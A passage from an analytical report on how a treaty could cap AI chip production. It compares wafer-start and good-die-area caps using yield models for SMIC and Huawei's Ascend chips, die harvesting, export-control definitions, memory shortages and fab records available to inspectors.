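Eighty 910B dies of 6.66 cm² have a combined area of 532 cm². A wafer therefore has about 106 cm² of good die area at a yield of 20 percent, and about 213 cm² at 40 percent. The totals below, in square metres, are these areas multiplied by the monthly wafer estimates. The last row is an upper limit, calculated as if SMIC used every advanced wafer for Ascend.

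| Wafers a month for Ascend | Good die area at 20% | Good die area at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 (Morgan Stanley, 2025) | 75 m² | 149 m² |
| 20,000 (Patel and colleagues, most in baseline) | 213 m² | 426 m² |
| 45,000 (all capacity, end of 2025) | 479 m² | 958 m² |

Excluding the ceiling, the highest total is 5.7 times the lowest. Wafer allocation accounts for a factor of 2.9 and yield for a factor of 2, so uncertainty about how many wafers carry AI chips matters more than uncertainty about how many dies pass. The allocation figures differ partly because they cover different dates: the 7,000 is for 2025, while the 20,000 is the peak of a forecast. Even an exact count of Ascend wafers would leave the good die area uncertain by a factor of two.

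In Morgan Stanley's projection, monthly good die area for Ascend increases sixfold between 2025 and 2027, with extra wafers contributing a factor of 2.6 and better yield a factor of 2.3. Replacing the doubtful 70 percent yield with 50 percent would reduce the growth to a little over fourfold.

Expected production of the Ascend 950 provides a rough check on the wafer estimates for 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.07 million Ascend 950s that year, which requires 2.14 million good dies, or about 2.7 million if a fifth of the packages fail. At yields of 38 to 58 percent, SMIC would need to start 2,700 to 4,100 wafers a month. At a yield of 20 percent, it would need to start about 7,800, or 13 percent of the monthly capacity of 60,000 wafers that Patel and colleagues expect it to have. Memory limits Huawei's output more than logic dies do, so SMIC may be starting more Ascend wafers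 than this output requires and storing the dies.

The mix of products also affects how much good die area the line produces. At a 70 percent yield, a wafer of phone processors provides about 440 cm², four times as much as a wafer of Ascend 910B dies at 20 percent. If SMIC started 45,000 wafers a month, 7,000 for Ascend and the rest for phones, and then moved another 13,000 from phones to Ascend, its good die area for AI chips would rise from 75 to 213 m² a month. Its total for all products would fall by about a quarter, from roughly 1,750 to 1,310 m². Output measured under a good-area cap on the whole line would therefore fall while AI chip production nearly tripled, and the number of wafers counted under a wafer cap would stay the same.

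## Dies sold with faulty parts switched off

Many of the 910B dies that CSIS's source did not count as fully functional are still worth selling. An AI die consists largely of dozens of copies of one block, the core, and software can spread its work over however many cores are available. If two of a die's 25 cores are faulty, the manufacturer can disable them and sell the die as a 23-core product. Because of this practice, called die harvesting, a fab's good die area depends on how a treaty defines "good".

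### Core counts in products on sale

Even Nvidia's H100 is a partly disabled die. The full design, called GH100, has 144 streaming multiprocessors, Nvidia's equivalent of cores (NVIDIA, 2022). The H100 version for large servers (SXM5) uses 132, and the version on a plug-in card (PCIe) uses 114. Both use only 50 of the die's 60 MB of shared cache and 10 of its 12 memory controllers. The cores sit in eight clusters, and a PCIe card may have seven or eight active, so two cards of the same model can have different parts switched off. Dies that can't run 132 cores reliably can ship as the PCIe version, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, though this is a vendor's page and so a weak source.

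Huawei's grades are harder to interpret. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed technical documents for the chips and for more than 20 server products that contain them. It found 30 to 32 active cores in the models of the original Ascend 910, which TSMC made, and 20 to 25 in the 910B models. CSET suggested that either the 910B still had 32 cores and SMIC's yields were too low to activate more than 25, or Huawei had designed a smaller die with fewer cores to get more dies from each wafer.

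According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, the 910B die appears to have 25 cores in photographs of the bare silicon and is almost 50% larger than the original, which measures 456 mm². This fits neither explanation. Most of the drop from 32 cores was therefore a design choice. Switching off faulty cores probably explains the range from 25 down to 20.

| Design | Cores in the full design | Active cores in the grades sold |
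|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GH100 | 144 | 132, 114 |
| Ascend 910 | 32 | 30 to 32 |
| Ascend 910B | 25 | 20 to 25 |
| Ascend 950 (two dies) | 36 | 36, 32, 28 |

The Ascend 950 figures come from Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, which takes them from Huawei's white paper. The lowest grades of the three newer designs all keep 78 to 80 percent of their cores switched on.

### How much harvesting adds to yield

Harvesting can only save a die if its defects fall in parts the die can do without. A defect in a core disables only that core, but a defect in the circuits that all the cores share, such as the network that connects them, usually ruins the whole die. A simple model treats the core area and the shared area separately.

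Suppose a die has n identical cores, each of area c, and shared circuits of area s. Under the Poisson model, a core has no defects with probability p = exp(−cD), and the shared circuits have none with probability exp(−sD). If the manufacturer accepts up to m dead cores, the share of dies that it can sell is

Y = exp(−sD) × Σ C(n, k) (1 − p)ᵏ pⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to m

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n cores are dead. The sum is the binomial probability that no more than m cores fail, the same calculation as for the chance of getting at most five sixes in 25 rolls of a die.

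A hypothetical die close to the 910B has an area of 665 mm² and a defect density of D = 0.26 per cm². Its 25 cores cover 60 percent of that area (399 mm², or about 16 mm² each), and shared circuits take up the other 266 mm². The die can still be sold if up to five cores fail.

- Each core has a 95.9 percent chance of having no defects, so on average about one core per die is dead.
- All 25 cores work on 35.4 percent of dies, and at least 20 work on 99.96 percent.
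- The shared circuits have no defects on 50.1 percent of dies.

Without harvesting, the yield is 0.354 × 0.501, or 18 percent, the same as the Poisson model gives for the whole die. With harvesting, it is 0.9996 × 0.501, or 50 percent. Of the 80 dies on a wafer, about 14 are perfect, another 26 can be sold with one to five dead cores, and 40 are lost, nearly all of them to defects in the shared circuits.

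Most of the gain comes from accepting the first few dead cores. Accepting one raises the yield to 37 percent, accepting two raises it to 46 percent, and accepting three raises it to 49 percent. Accepting a fourth and fifth adds less than one percentage point in total. Accepting more would add almost nothing, because the shared circuits limit the yield to 50 percent regardless of the cores.

The 60 percent is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. CSET says each core on the original Ascend 910 measured 1.9 by 3 mm, so the 32 cores covered only 40 percent of that die. At that share, harvesting would raise the yield to 35 percent instead of 50. But Nvidia's figures show that designers can also switch off parts of the cache and some memory controllers, so the area that tolerates defects may be larger than the cores alone.

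Clustered defects make harvesting less valuable. In the negative binomial model with α = 3 and the same D, about 26 percent of dies are perfect and 54 percent are saleable, so harvesting roughly doubles the yield, compared with almost tripling it in the Poisson model. Clustering leaves more dies without defects and puts many of the defects on dies that were already unsaleable.

### Three pass rules for one wafer

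A good-area cap could treat these dies in at least three ways. A perfect-die rule counts only dies with no dead cores. An enabled-area rule counts the area of every saleable die, minus its disabled cores. A full-area rule counts the whole area of every saleable die. The table applies these rules to one wafer of the hypothetical die, assuming the manufacturer sells every die as a 20-core product with 88 percent of its area enabled.

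| Pass rule | Counted area at D = 0.26 | Counted area at D = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect-die | 9,400 mm² | 27,400 mm² |
| Enabled-area | 23,400 mm² | 35,900 mm² |
| Full-area | 26,600 mm² | 40,800 mm² |

At the higher defect density, the full-area count is 2.8 times the perfect-die count for the same wafer. Morgan Stanley's 2025 figure for SMIC's Ascend line is 7,000 wafer starts a month. At that rate, the monthly total for such wafers would be 66 m² under the perfect-die rule and 186 m² under the full-area rule.

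Harvesting always brings usable area closer to wafer area. In this case, the saleable dies cover 38 percent of the wafer, compared with 13 percent for the perfect ones. A full-area count would rise with the usable area, but a perfect-die count would stay at 9,400 mm² and leave the other 17,200 mm² of saleable silicon outside the cap.

In proportional terms, harvesting matters most where defects are common. As long as the allowance for dead cores is generous, it multiplies the number of saleable dies by about

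exp(D × total core area)

which is 2.8 at a D of 0.26 and 1.5 at 0.10. A perfect-die rule would therefore miss nearly two-thirds of the saleable area from the fab with more defects and one-third from the cleaner one. In square millimetres, the uncounted area per wafer peaks at a D of about 0.23. On worse lines it shrinks again, because so many dies have defects in their shared circuits that there are few left to save.

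A manufacturer could also evade the perfect-die rule by disabling one core on a perfect die, if inspectors classified dies by the configuration sold rather than by test results. The die would lose 4 percent of its arithmetic capacity, and none of its 665 mm² would count toward the cap.

An enabled-area rule is fairer in principle, but the enabled area may not be decided by wafer sort. That test shows which cores work, while the designer may not choose how many to enable until after packaging, when it knows how fast the chip runs and which grades customers want. Dies in a die bank might therefore not have a grade yet. The rule also doesn't account for speed. CSET's analysis of the 910B3 and 910B4 implies that both have 20 active cores, so their enabled areas would be identical even though the 910B3 runs at 1.8 GHz and the 910B4 probably at 1.65 GHz.

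A full-area rule overstates the working silicon. If every die has 20 enabled cores, the count is 14 percent higher than the enabled area. But the rule needs only a list of saleable dies and the size of each, and a manufacturer can't lower the total by switching off parts of a die. Negotiators would still have to set the minimum number of working cores for a die to count as saleable, or a fab could call a 19-core die scrap and sell it later. The MIRI draft is stricter, because it counts broken chips until they are certified as destroyed.

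### Grades that change later

A die's grade is partly a commercial decision, and the manufacturer can change it without making more silicon. CSET believes that Huawei cut the specification of its top 910B model, the 910B1, from 25 active cores to 24. In the model above, that change would raise the share of dies that qualify for the top grade from 18 to 37 percent. CSET also found that documents for the best 910C first listed 50 cores, which would have required two perfect dies, and later listed 24. It thinks manufacturing problems may be the reason.

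The 24-core grade also affects how to interpret SMIC's reported yield. Dies with one dead core would meet the top specification, so CSIS's source might have counted them as fully functional. If so, a 20 percent yield would imply a defect density of about 0.38 per cm² in this model, instead of 0.24. At 0.38, the model predicts a 59 percent yield for a 137 mm² phone processor, in the middle of CSIS's range for such chips. At 0.24, the prediction falls just outside that range. This is some evidence that the source counted dies with one dead core, but it depends on the assumption that cores occupy 60 percent of the die.

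The speed and voltage limits that dies must meet can also change. Cambricon's reported yield excludes dies that fail those limits. If the company introduced a slower grade, some stored rejects could pass a retest. A cap on good die area that counted each die only once, at its first wafer sort, would leave these dies out. The treaty would have to add them to the total when they passed, and inspectors would have to know where the rejects had been in the meantime.

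Manufacturers also disable parts that work. According to a CSIS account quoted in Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, Nvidia responded to US export controls by blowing fuses on A100 chips to slow the links between chips below the legal threshold, then sold them to China as the A800. The chips' arithmetic speed did not change, so none of the three pass rules would distinguish an A800 from an A100.

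Manufacturers with good production lines probably often disable working cores to fill orders for a cheaper grade, because few of their dies have enough faults to meet that demand. In the hypothetical case, the average saleable die has 24 working cores at a defect density of D = 0.26 and 24.6 at D = 0.10. If the manufacturer sells every die with 20 cores enabled, each wafer contains about 2,500 mm² of working cores that are switched off at D = 0.26, and about 4,500 mm² at D = 0.10.

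Whether those cores could be turned back on depends on how the manufacturer disabled them. Blowing a fuse, a tiny link in the circuit that a strong current breaks, can disable a core permanently if the design makes the break impossible to bypass. If firmware (the software built into the chip or its circuit board) keeps a core off, new firmware may turn it on again. In 2009, some owners of AMD's three-core Phenom II processors found that a motherboard setting restored the fourth core, which often worked. Under an enabled-area rule, a state could therefore stockpile 20-core dies and gain a fifth more arithmetic from many of them after leaving the treaty. Negotiators could avoid this problem with a full-area rule, or they could deduct only the cores that inspectors had confirmed to be permanently disabled.

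### "Applicable die area" in US export controls

US export law already defines which silicon area counts. Entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, which covers advanced AI chips, uses a measure called performance density, the chip's total processing performance divided by its "applicable die area". Total processing performance is the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. According to the Federal Register (2025), applicable die area "includes all die area of logic dies manufactured with a process node" that uses non-planar transistors, such as the fin-shaped ones in SMIC's N+3.

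The definition counts "all die area" without deducting disabled cores, so it is a full-area rule. Whether disabled area counts can change how the law treats a chip. A chip falls under 3A090.a, the higher of the entry's two performance categories, if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or if it is at least 1,600 and the performance density is at least 5.92. Suppose the hypothetical 20-core die had a processing performance of 3,700. Its performance density would be 5.6 over the full 665 mm², which keeps it in the lower category, but 6.3 over the enabled 585 mm², which would put it under 3A090.a.

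The same entry estimates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the transistor density of the manufacturing process by the area of each die. If the estimate is too close to a threshold of 30 billion, the fab or packager may count transistors from the design file instead. Both methods include transistors in cores that the manufacturer has switched off. At Epoch AI's density figure for N+3, about 265 mm² of silicon holds 30 billion transistors, so a single Ascend 950 die would be well over the threshold.

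The definition still appears to be in force. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which administers the controls, relied on the technical note that contains it when easing its review of some chip exports to China. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, changes what fabs and packagers must show before they export advanced logic chips, but its summary mentions no change to how die area is measured.

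A treaty could borrow the wording, but the incentives would be reversed. The export rule divides by area, so a company gains by declaring more of it and would want dead cores counted. Under a good-area cap, a state would want them left out to keep its area low. Disputes under a treaty would therefore be about silicon that someone wanted to exclude, rather than add, as under the US definition.

The scope of the US definition would also need to change. Fabs have used non-planar transistors since roughly the 16nm generation, so the definition includes dies from older lines that an advanced-node cap would not cover. It also doesn't specify which dies pass testing, because export controls apply to chips that are ready to ship. A treaty that counted dies at wafer sort would have to add a pass criterion, with a minimum number of working cores for each design.

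## How the two caps treat unequal and improving yields

Suppose two states each have a fab that makes 665 mm² AI dies, the size Huawei used in the Ascend 910C. The weaker fab has 0.26 defects per cm², and the cleaner fab has 0.10. Each wafer holds 80 dies, neither fab scraps any wafers, and a die passes only if it has no defects. Under the Poisson model, 18 percent of the weaker fab's dies pass, compared with 51 percent of the cleaner fab's.

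If a treaty allowed each state 10,000 wafer starts a month, the weaker fab would get about 142,000 good dies and the cleaner fab about 411,000. If it instead allowed each state 100 million mm² (100 m²) of good die area a month, both fabs would get about 150,000 good dies, but the weaker fab would have to start about 10,600 wafers and the cleaner fab about 3,700. The fabs differ by a factor of 2.9 in dies under the wafer cap and in wafers under the good-area cap. Clustered defects would reduce that factor to about 2.1.

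### Equal wafers or equal area

The published proposals don't discuss which of these would be fair. Scher and colleagues come closest, warning that using different inspection methods at different data centres could make their agreement less viable if states saw it as unfair. Their draft gives the United States and China each a veto over production limits, so neither could impose a unit that the other rejected.

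The state with the weaker fab could object that an equal wafer cap gives it a third as many good dies, and that the other side is partly to blame for its low yield. Patel and colleagues list export controls among the causes of SMIC's poor yields. If one state's export controls hold down another's yield, the second state gets a smaller share of the world's AI chips under a wafer cap.

The state with the cleaner fab could reply that a wafer cap restricts both sides in the same way, that its extra dies come from years of engineering, and that the other state is free to improve. It could also object that if it had built a fab for 10,000 wafers a month, a good-area cap would force it to leave 63 percent of that capacity unused while its rival's fab ran at full capacity.

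Equal good die area wouldn't give the two sides equal computing power. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion operations per second in a 4-bit number format, and the Ascend 950 performs 2 quadrillion. The B300 has roughly 1,600 mm² of logic and the Ascend 950 about 800 mm², so the B300 performs more than three times as many operations per square millimetre. A good-area cap would therefore still favour the state with the better designs and denser process, and a wafer cap would also let that state benefit from its higher yield. If the aim is to limit how much AI hardware each side gains, the weaker state's argument for counting good area is the better one.

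A treaty needn't set equal limits. Scher and colleagues want their limits to cover the replacement of ageing chips and modest expansion, and the US drug quotas that Al Ramiah and colleagues take as a model depend on projected legitimate use. Both approaches start from the number of chips a country needs. Negotiators would have to assume a yield to convert that number into wafers, and the assumption would soon be out of date.

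### What happens as yields improve

Suppose the weaker fab has the machines for 10,600 wafer starts a month and gradually lowers its defect density to 0.10. The third column shows its output under the wafer cap of 10,000 starts, and the last two show its position under the good-area cap of 100 m².

| Defect density | Die yield | Good dies a month, wafer cap | Wafer starts allowed, good-area cap | Unused starts, good-area cap |
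|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 per cm² | 18% | 142,000 | 10,600 | 0 |
| 0.22 per cm² | 23% | 185,000 | 8,100 | 2,500 |
| 0.18 per cm² | 30% | 242,000 | 6,200 | 4,400 |
| 0.14 per cm² | 39% | 315,000 | 4,800 | 5,800 |
| 0.10 per cm² | 51% | 411,000 | 3,700 | 6,900 |

The fab's output nearly triples without breaching the wafer cap. The gain is limited because 10,000 wafers hold only 800,000 of these dies. Even with a perfect yield, the weaker fab could produce only 5.6 times its original output, and the cleaner fab 1.9 times. If both fabs keep improving, their outputs under an equal wafer cap therefore become less unequal.

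It is uncertain whether SMIC could improve this much. Patel and colleagues expect its yields to rise as its 7nm-class processes mature, and they describe higher yields as a way for SMIC to make more Ascend dies without giving Huawei more wafers. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) is more pessimistic about N+3. It predicts low yields for data-centre chips because the process is new and relies on deep ultraviolet light. Practice can fix only the first problem. TechInsights called the process unviable for such chips, but Epoch AI reports that a version of the Ascend 950, whose dies SMIC makes on N+3, was already in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. Huawei's choice of smaller dies may have made this possible.

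A treaty could try to stop fabs from learning to raise their yields. The MIRI draft restricts research into "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components", and its technical body would decide which research to prohibit and which only to monitor. But much of the work that raises yield is closer to maintenance, such as finding the machine that sheds particles, and it would be odd for a treaty to forbid that. Fabs also benefit from what other fabs learn. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong at the government's direction, so a national wafer cap could cover several lines that all benefit from one line's progress.

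Under the good-area cap, the fab makes the same number of dies throughout but has to cut its starts by about two-thirds. Running fewer wafers would slow its learning. It would still have its machines, though, so a fab at the bottom of the table could almost triple its output after withdrawal without buying any more. Article VI of the MIRI draft gives "accumulation of excess chip production capacity that could enable rapid breakout" as the reason for having a production limit.

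The same paragraph of the draft also aims to prevent stockpiling, which the wafer cap does less well. Epoch AI assumes that five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. If logic takes equally long, a state under the good-area cap that withdrew at a defect density of 0.10 and restarted its 6,900 unused wafers a month would get seven months of extra output in its first year, or about 2 million dies. Under the wafer cap, the same fab would already be making 261,000 more dies a month than the good-area cap allows, so it would make 2 million extra dies in less than eight months while still complying fully.

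A state could also use those extra dies on the day it withdrew, whereas restarting the machines would give other states several months to react. Before a withdrawal, inspectors would at least know where the finished chips were, because the draft requires owners to keep almost all of them in monitored facilities. Unused machines are harder to neutralise without destroying the line. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite imagery and electricity monitoring to check that a fab has shut down, but these methods would work better for a closed fab than for one running at a third of its capacity. Still, for an agreement meant to last years, a fixed wafer cap seems more dangerous than a cap on good die area if yields are rising quickly, because the extra stock grows every month.

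The good-area cap's weakness also depends on how many machines a state can obtain. The MIRI draft requires the Executive Council's consensus for any transfer of equipment for making AI chips, even within a country, and the Council must consider the risk that the recipient will leave the agreement. This would slow the growth of capacity under either cap, but a fab could still get more good dies out of the machines it already had. Secret capacity is a smaller worry, since Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a covert fab could not produce frontier AI chips today.

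### Incentives for the fab and the chip designer

A wafer cap makes wafers scarce, so anything that gets more working silicon out of each one becomes more valuable. Besides raising yield, a manufacturer could make smaller dies. Switching to 400 mm² dies would more than double the weaker fab's good area. Die harvesting could do even more. With the hypothetical 25-core die that tolerates up to five dead cores, the weaker fab could sell about 400,000 dies a month instead of 142,000. This gain is almost as large as that from cutting the defect density to 0.10, and the manufacturer would only have to change which dies it is willing to sell.

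Farm policy has had the same problem. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare chip quotas to the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, which paid farmers to produce less. American programmes of this kind often limited acreage, and farmers responded by retiring their poorest land and using more fertiliser on the rest, so harvests fell by less than the planted area. A fab under a wafer cap would have similar reasons to use its quota on its best line and inspect each wafer more carefully.

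Under a good-area cap, a failed die does not count against the state's allowance. The fab still pays for the wafer, so it has no reason to waste silicon deliberately, but it has less reason to avoid waste. Designers might return to large dies, which keep more communication within one piece of silicon. At a defect density of 0.26, filling the 100 m² allowance takes about 10,600 wafers with 665 mm² dies and about 4,900 with 400 mm² dies. A state with spare wafers could choose the larger dies and accept the extra failures.

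The good-area cap also gives a fab a motive to report good dies as failures, because the treaty doesn't count rejected dies. This is easier to hide when yield is low. At its limit, the weaker fab produces about 847,000 dies a month, of which 697,000 fail. If it reported a tenth of its good dies as failures, its rejects would grow by 2 percent and its reported yield would fall from 17.7 to about 16 percent, which inspectors might attribute to a bad month. The cleaner fab has about 142,000 failures a month, so hiding the same number of dies would increase its rejects by more than 10 percent and cut its reported yield from 51 to 46 percent.

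A wafer cap gives fabs no motive to lie about yield, because yield doesn't affect the count. They would instead have a motive to hide wafer starts, or to claim that wafers carrying AI dies were for something else.

### Phone chips on the same lines

The two-state example assumes that each fab makes only AI dies. On lines that also make other chips, like SMIC's, a wafer cap could limit all wafers or only those used for AI dies.

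A cap on all advanced wafers would also limit production of chips that aren't used for AI. Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring AI chip production would have little effect on other products, and their draft leaves trade in other advanced chips unrestricted among member states. The broader cap would give up much of that advantage and worsen the shortage of 7nm-class capacity that Liang and Li describe.

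Such a cap would also limit AI chips only weakly, because a state could shift wafers to them from other products. Huawei has already done this. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that SMIC made the Kirin 9000S phone processor and the Ascend 910B at the same fab, and that Huawei prioritized the Ascend when capacity ran short.

Small shifts in how SMIC allocates its advanced capacity can have large effects on AI chip output. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of that capacity. At 60,000 wafers a month, making a million good 910C dies a year would take about 9 percent of capacity if 20 percent of the dies passed, and a little over 4 percent if 40 percent passed. At a 20 percent yield and SMIC's estimated end-of-2025 capacity of 45,000 wafers a month, moving one percentage point of capacity from phones to Ascend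 would add about 86,000 good dies a year, enough for 43,000 Ascend 910Cs before packaging losses.

China could also free up SMIC's capacity for AI by importing other chips, such as phone processors. Patel and colleagues point out that TSMC already makes phone processors for Oppo and Xiaomi, and they believe that Huawei has obtained data-centre processors and networking chips from TSMC too. Under a cap of 45,000 wafers a month on all products, SMIC could increase its Ascend production from 7,000 wafers a month to 45,000. If its defect density also fell from 0.26 to 0.10, it would make more than 18 times as many AI dies and still comply with the cap.

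Counting only AI wafers closes that loophole, as long as inspectors can tell what each wafer is for. The good-area cap also has to count AI chips separately, because at SMIC's yields, switching from phone chips to AI chips lowers the combined good area.

### Good dies that wait for memory

A good die can still be ruined in packaging, and it needs HBM, which China is short of. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Chinese firms had acquired 13 million HBM stacks from abroad. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of US controls and their enforcement. The 13 million stacks were enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, which use eight each.

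Once that memory ran out, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to collapse. They forecast about 300,000 910Cs for 2026 with Chinese-made HBM, but more than 5 million if there were enough memory for every available logic die. The upper figure looks optimistic. Five million chips need 10 million dies, and at 20,000 wafers a month, the most that their baseline scenario gives Ascend, more than half of the dies would have to pass. Even if the true figure were much lower, millions of good dies would still lack memory.

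Huawei avoided part of this problem by designing a chip that doesn't need HBM. Half of the 1.5 million Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 probably use slower memory similar to the kind in phones. The last column below gives the total logic area in the finished chips, assuming 800 mm² for an Ascend 950 and 1,330 mm² for a 910C.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | Logic area |
|---|---|---|---|
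| Ascend 950PR | slower, non-HBM | 750,000 | 600 m² |
| Ascend 910C | stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 572 m² |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 192 m² |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 64 m² |

The 1,428 m² total averages 119 m² a month, above the 100 m² limit in the two-state example. Huawei must have used more good dies than this total implies if, as Epoch AI assumes, 20 percent of packages fail. At that rate, 150,000 good dies make 75,000 two-die packages, of which 60,000 work. If the packaging yield rose to 95 percent, the same dies would make about 71,000 working chips, but the amount counted under either cap would not change.

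More recent reports suggest that the memory shortage has not eased. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) cites Reuters sources who said in September that Huawei had raised the price of the Ascend 950DT card by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Epoch AI had assumed about $20,000 for the chip. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Huawei was telling some customers in November to find their own HBM. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer yet makes HBM in volume. If so, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high, and more of SMIC's dies will end up in storage.

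While memory is this scarce, a cap on logic may have no effect on the number of finished chips, but it would still limit how many dies a state could store for later. That limit will matter more as memory production grows. In Epoch AI's model, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, grows from 30,000 HBM wafer starts a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei could also stretch its memory supply by pairing more logic with each gigabyte, which Epoch AI notes could make SMIC's wafer output the bottleneck again.

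### The year in which a stored die counts

Chipmakers can stockpile dies in die banks before making them into finished chips, so both counts can differ from finished chip output in timing as well as number. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and they credit this die bank with keeping Huawei's production going through 2024 and 2025. At 665 mm² each, the dies have a total area of about 1,930 m², or more than 19 months' allowance under a cap of 100 m² a month.

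Suppose TSMC starts a wafer in October 2024, its dies pass wafer sort in January 2025, and Huawei packages them in 2026. A wafer cap would count the wafer against Taiwan in 2024, and a good-area cap would count the dies against Taiwan in 2025. A cap on finished chips would count them against China in 2026. If the treaty took effect at the start of 2026, neither the wafer cap nor the good-area cap would count these dies.

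Counting dies at wafer sort makes the most sense for a treaty concerned with breakout. Counting at packaging would leave banks of unpackaged dies outside the limit, while counting at wafer start would include dies that never worked. But a count at wafer sort has to begin with an inventory of all dies already in storage. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let governments adjust chip quotas in response to hardware stockpiles, and that calculation would have to include unpackaged dies. Otherwise, a state that expected a treaty would have a strong incentive to fill its die bank before signing.

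## What records and inspectors could confirm about wafer starts

Wafers come in standard sizes, and a fab already tracks each one because losing it can waste months of machine time. This should make them easy to count, but a treaty first has to define which wafers to include, and most of the records that would confirm the total belong to the company whose output the treaty limits.

### Which wafers count

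US export rules already define advanced chips. The August 2026 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* counts a logic chip as advanced if it has non-planar transistors or comes from a process of the 16/14nm generation or below. It also covers flash memory with at least 128 layers, and DRAM that meets any of three criteria, one of which is more than 3,000 vertical connections through each die. A wafer cap based on this definition would apply to 14nm lines as well as 7nm-class ones, and probably to HBM, because its stacked dies need thousands of those connections.

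Another US rule, in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), sets the boundary for older logic at the 28nm generation, so a planar 22nm process falls between the two rules' boundaries. A cap needs a single boundary. Since "7nm" is only a label, the boundary should be a dimension inspectors can measure on a finished wafer, such as fin or wire spacing.

Negotiators would also have to decide which lines to watch. Many machines can process both 14nm and 7nm wafers, and a fab can change the planned sequence of steps for a wafer after production begins. The safest rule would count every production wafer that enters a line capable of 7nm-class work, even if the fab says the wafer is for an older product.

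Under that rule, a countable wafer start is the release of one 300 mm wafer into a listed line to build transistors on it. The definition leaves out test wafers, the blanks that fabs use to measure film thickness, check for stray particles or fill empty slots in a furnace. Fabs use them in large numbers and polish many for reuse. Leaving them out is reasonable because they never carry a chip. However, they come from the same deliveries as production wafers, and a fab could hide starts among them.

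Engineering lots, which a fab runs to try out a process or a new design, should count toward the cap. Their dies often work, and if they were exempt, a fab could easily evade the cap by labelling other wafers "engineering". A more lenient treaty could exempt a small fixed number of engineering wafers at each fab.

A reworked wafer still counts as one start. When a printed pattern is misaligned, the fab strips off the light-sensitive coating and prints the layer again, so the wafer passes through the same machine twice.

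A wafer that moves between plants should count once, when it enters the first listed line, even if an unlisted plant has already built some of its layers. Otherwise a state could build the transistors at one site and the wiring at another, and report no start at either. SMIC's licensing of its processes to Hua Hong could make such transfers easier.

### What a fab records about each wafer

A wafer's records begin with its supplier, which can mark each wafer with a laser. Solid State Technology's *Notchless wafer standard approved* (2015) describes the standard for marking the backs of polished wafers with a small code made of square cells. According to Barcodesoft, a vendor of software for these codes, each code contains an eight-character wafer number assigned by the supplier, a two-character supplier code and two check characters. The check characters help catch misread codes, but a forger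 could calculate them too.

When the fab releases wafers into production, workers or robots load them into carriers, which usually hold 25 each on 300 mm lines. The manufacturing execution system, the software that schedules and records production, tracks the wafers as a lot. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022) uses data from a Bosch fab where each lot received its number on release, and the system logged how many wafers the lot contained at the beginning and end of every step. An inspector with similar logs could see when and at which machine a lot lost wafers.

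Overhead vehicles carry the lots between machines, and the transport system logs their movements. The machines also track individual wafers. *Specification for Substrate Tracking*, a standard from the industry association SEMI, requires machines to provide the tracking services, while the factory system manages the information. The fab therefore controls the central record, but a forger would also have to change the data held by the machines and the transport system.

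| Record | What it shows | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's delivery note | how many blanks arrived, and their numbers | the supplier; the fab could alter its own copy |
| Laser mark | which wafer this is | the supplier, or a fab that polishes off the mark and adds another |
| Lot record | when the fab started the wafer, and its route | the fab's system administrators |
| Carrier movements | where the lot has been | the fab's transport staff or administrators |
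| Machine logs | which wafers entered each machine | the fab, or the machine's maker if it has access |
| Lithography exposures | how many times the fab printed each layer | the fab, or the machine's maker if it has access |
| Scrap report | which wafers broke or failed, and where | the fab |
| Shipping papers | how many finished wafers left | the fab; the recipient could alter its own copy |

Normally, only delivery and shipment records have copies outside the fab. Even those copies are weak evidence when the supplier, the fab and the customer are all in the same country and answer to the same government.

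A machine log can list a wafer as "in process" before the machine has done anything to it, because the status changes as soon as the wafer enters, according to a SEMI committee note. This matters little for a wafer count, because inspectors need to establish that the wafer was present. The standard provides for a reader on the machine that checks the wafer's identity, according to another SEMI committee note. Inspectors could compare those readings with the supplier's list of wafer numbers.

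Real production logs are large, and even honestly kept ones can contain gaps. Rahman, McCreadie and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing*, studied 22 lots from a 200 mm line belonging to Seagate, the hard-drive maker. The lots generated 10,865 records from 186 machines over two months, with separate entries for rework, and the median route had 646 steps. In 4 percent of the records, the times for processing, waiting and transport did not add up to the total, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to events that the system missed or logged late. These timing errors don't imply that any wafers were missing, and inspectors who treated every inconsistency as cheating would raise many false alarms.

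The Seagate logs left out product details, recipes and yields to protect the company's secrets. A fab could give inspectors similarly trimmed logs, because counting wafers requires none of that information. It could also submit the logs daily in a form it can't change later, as in the tamper-proof ledger that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. This would stop the fab from changing old entries before a visit, but not from making false ones.

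### The wafer balance

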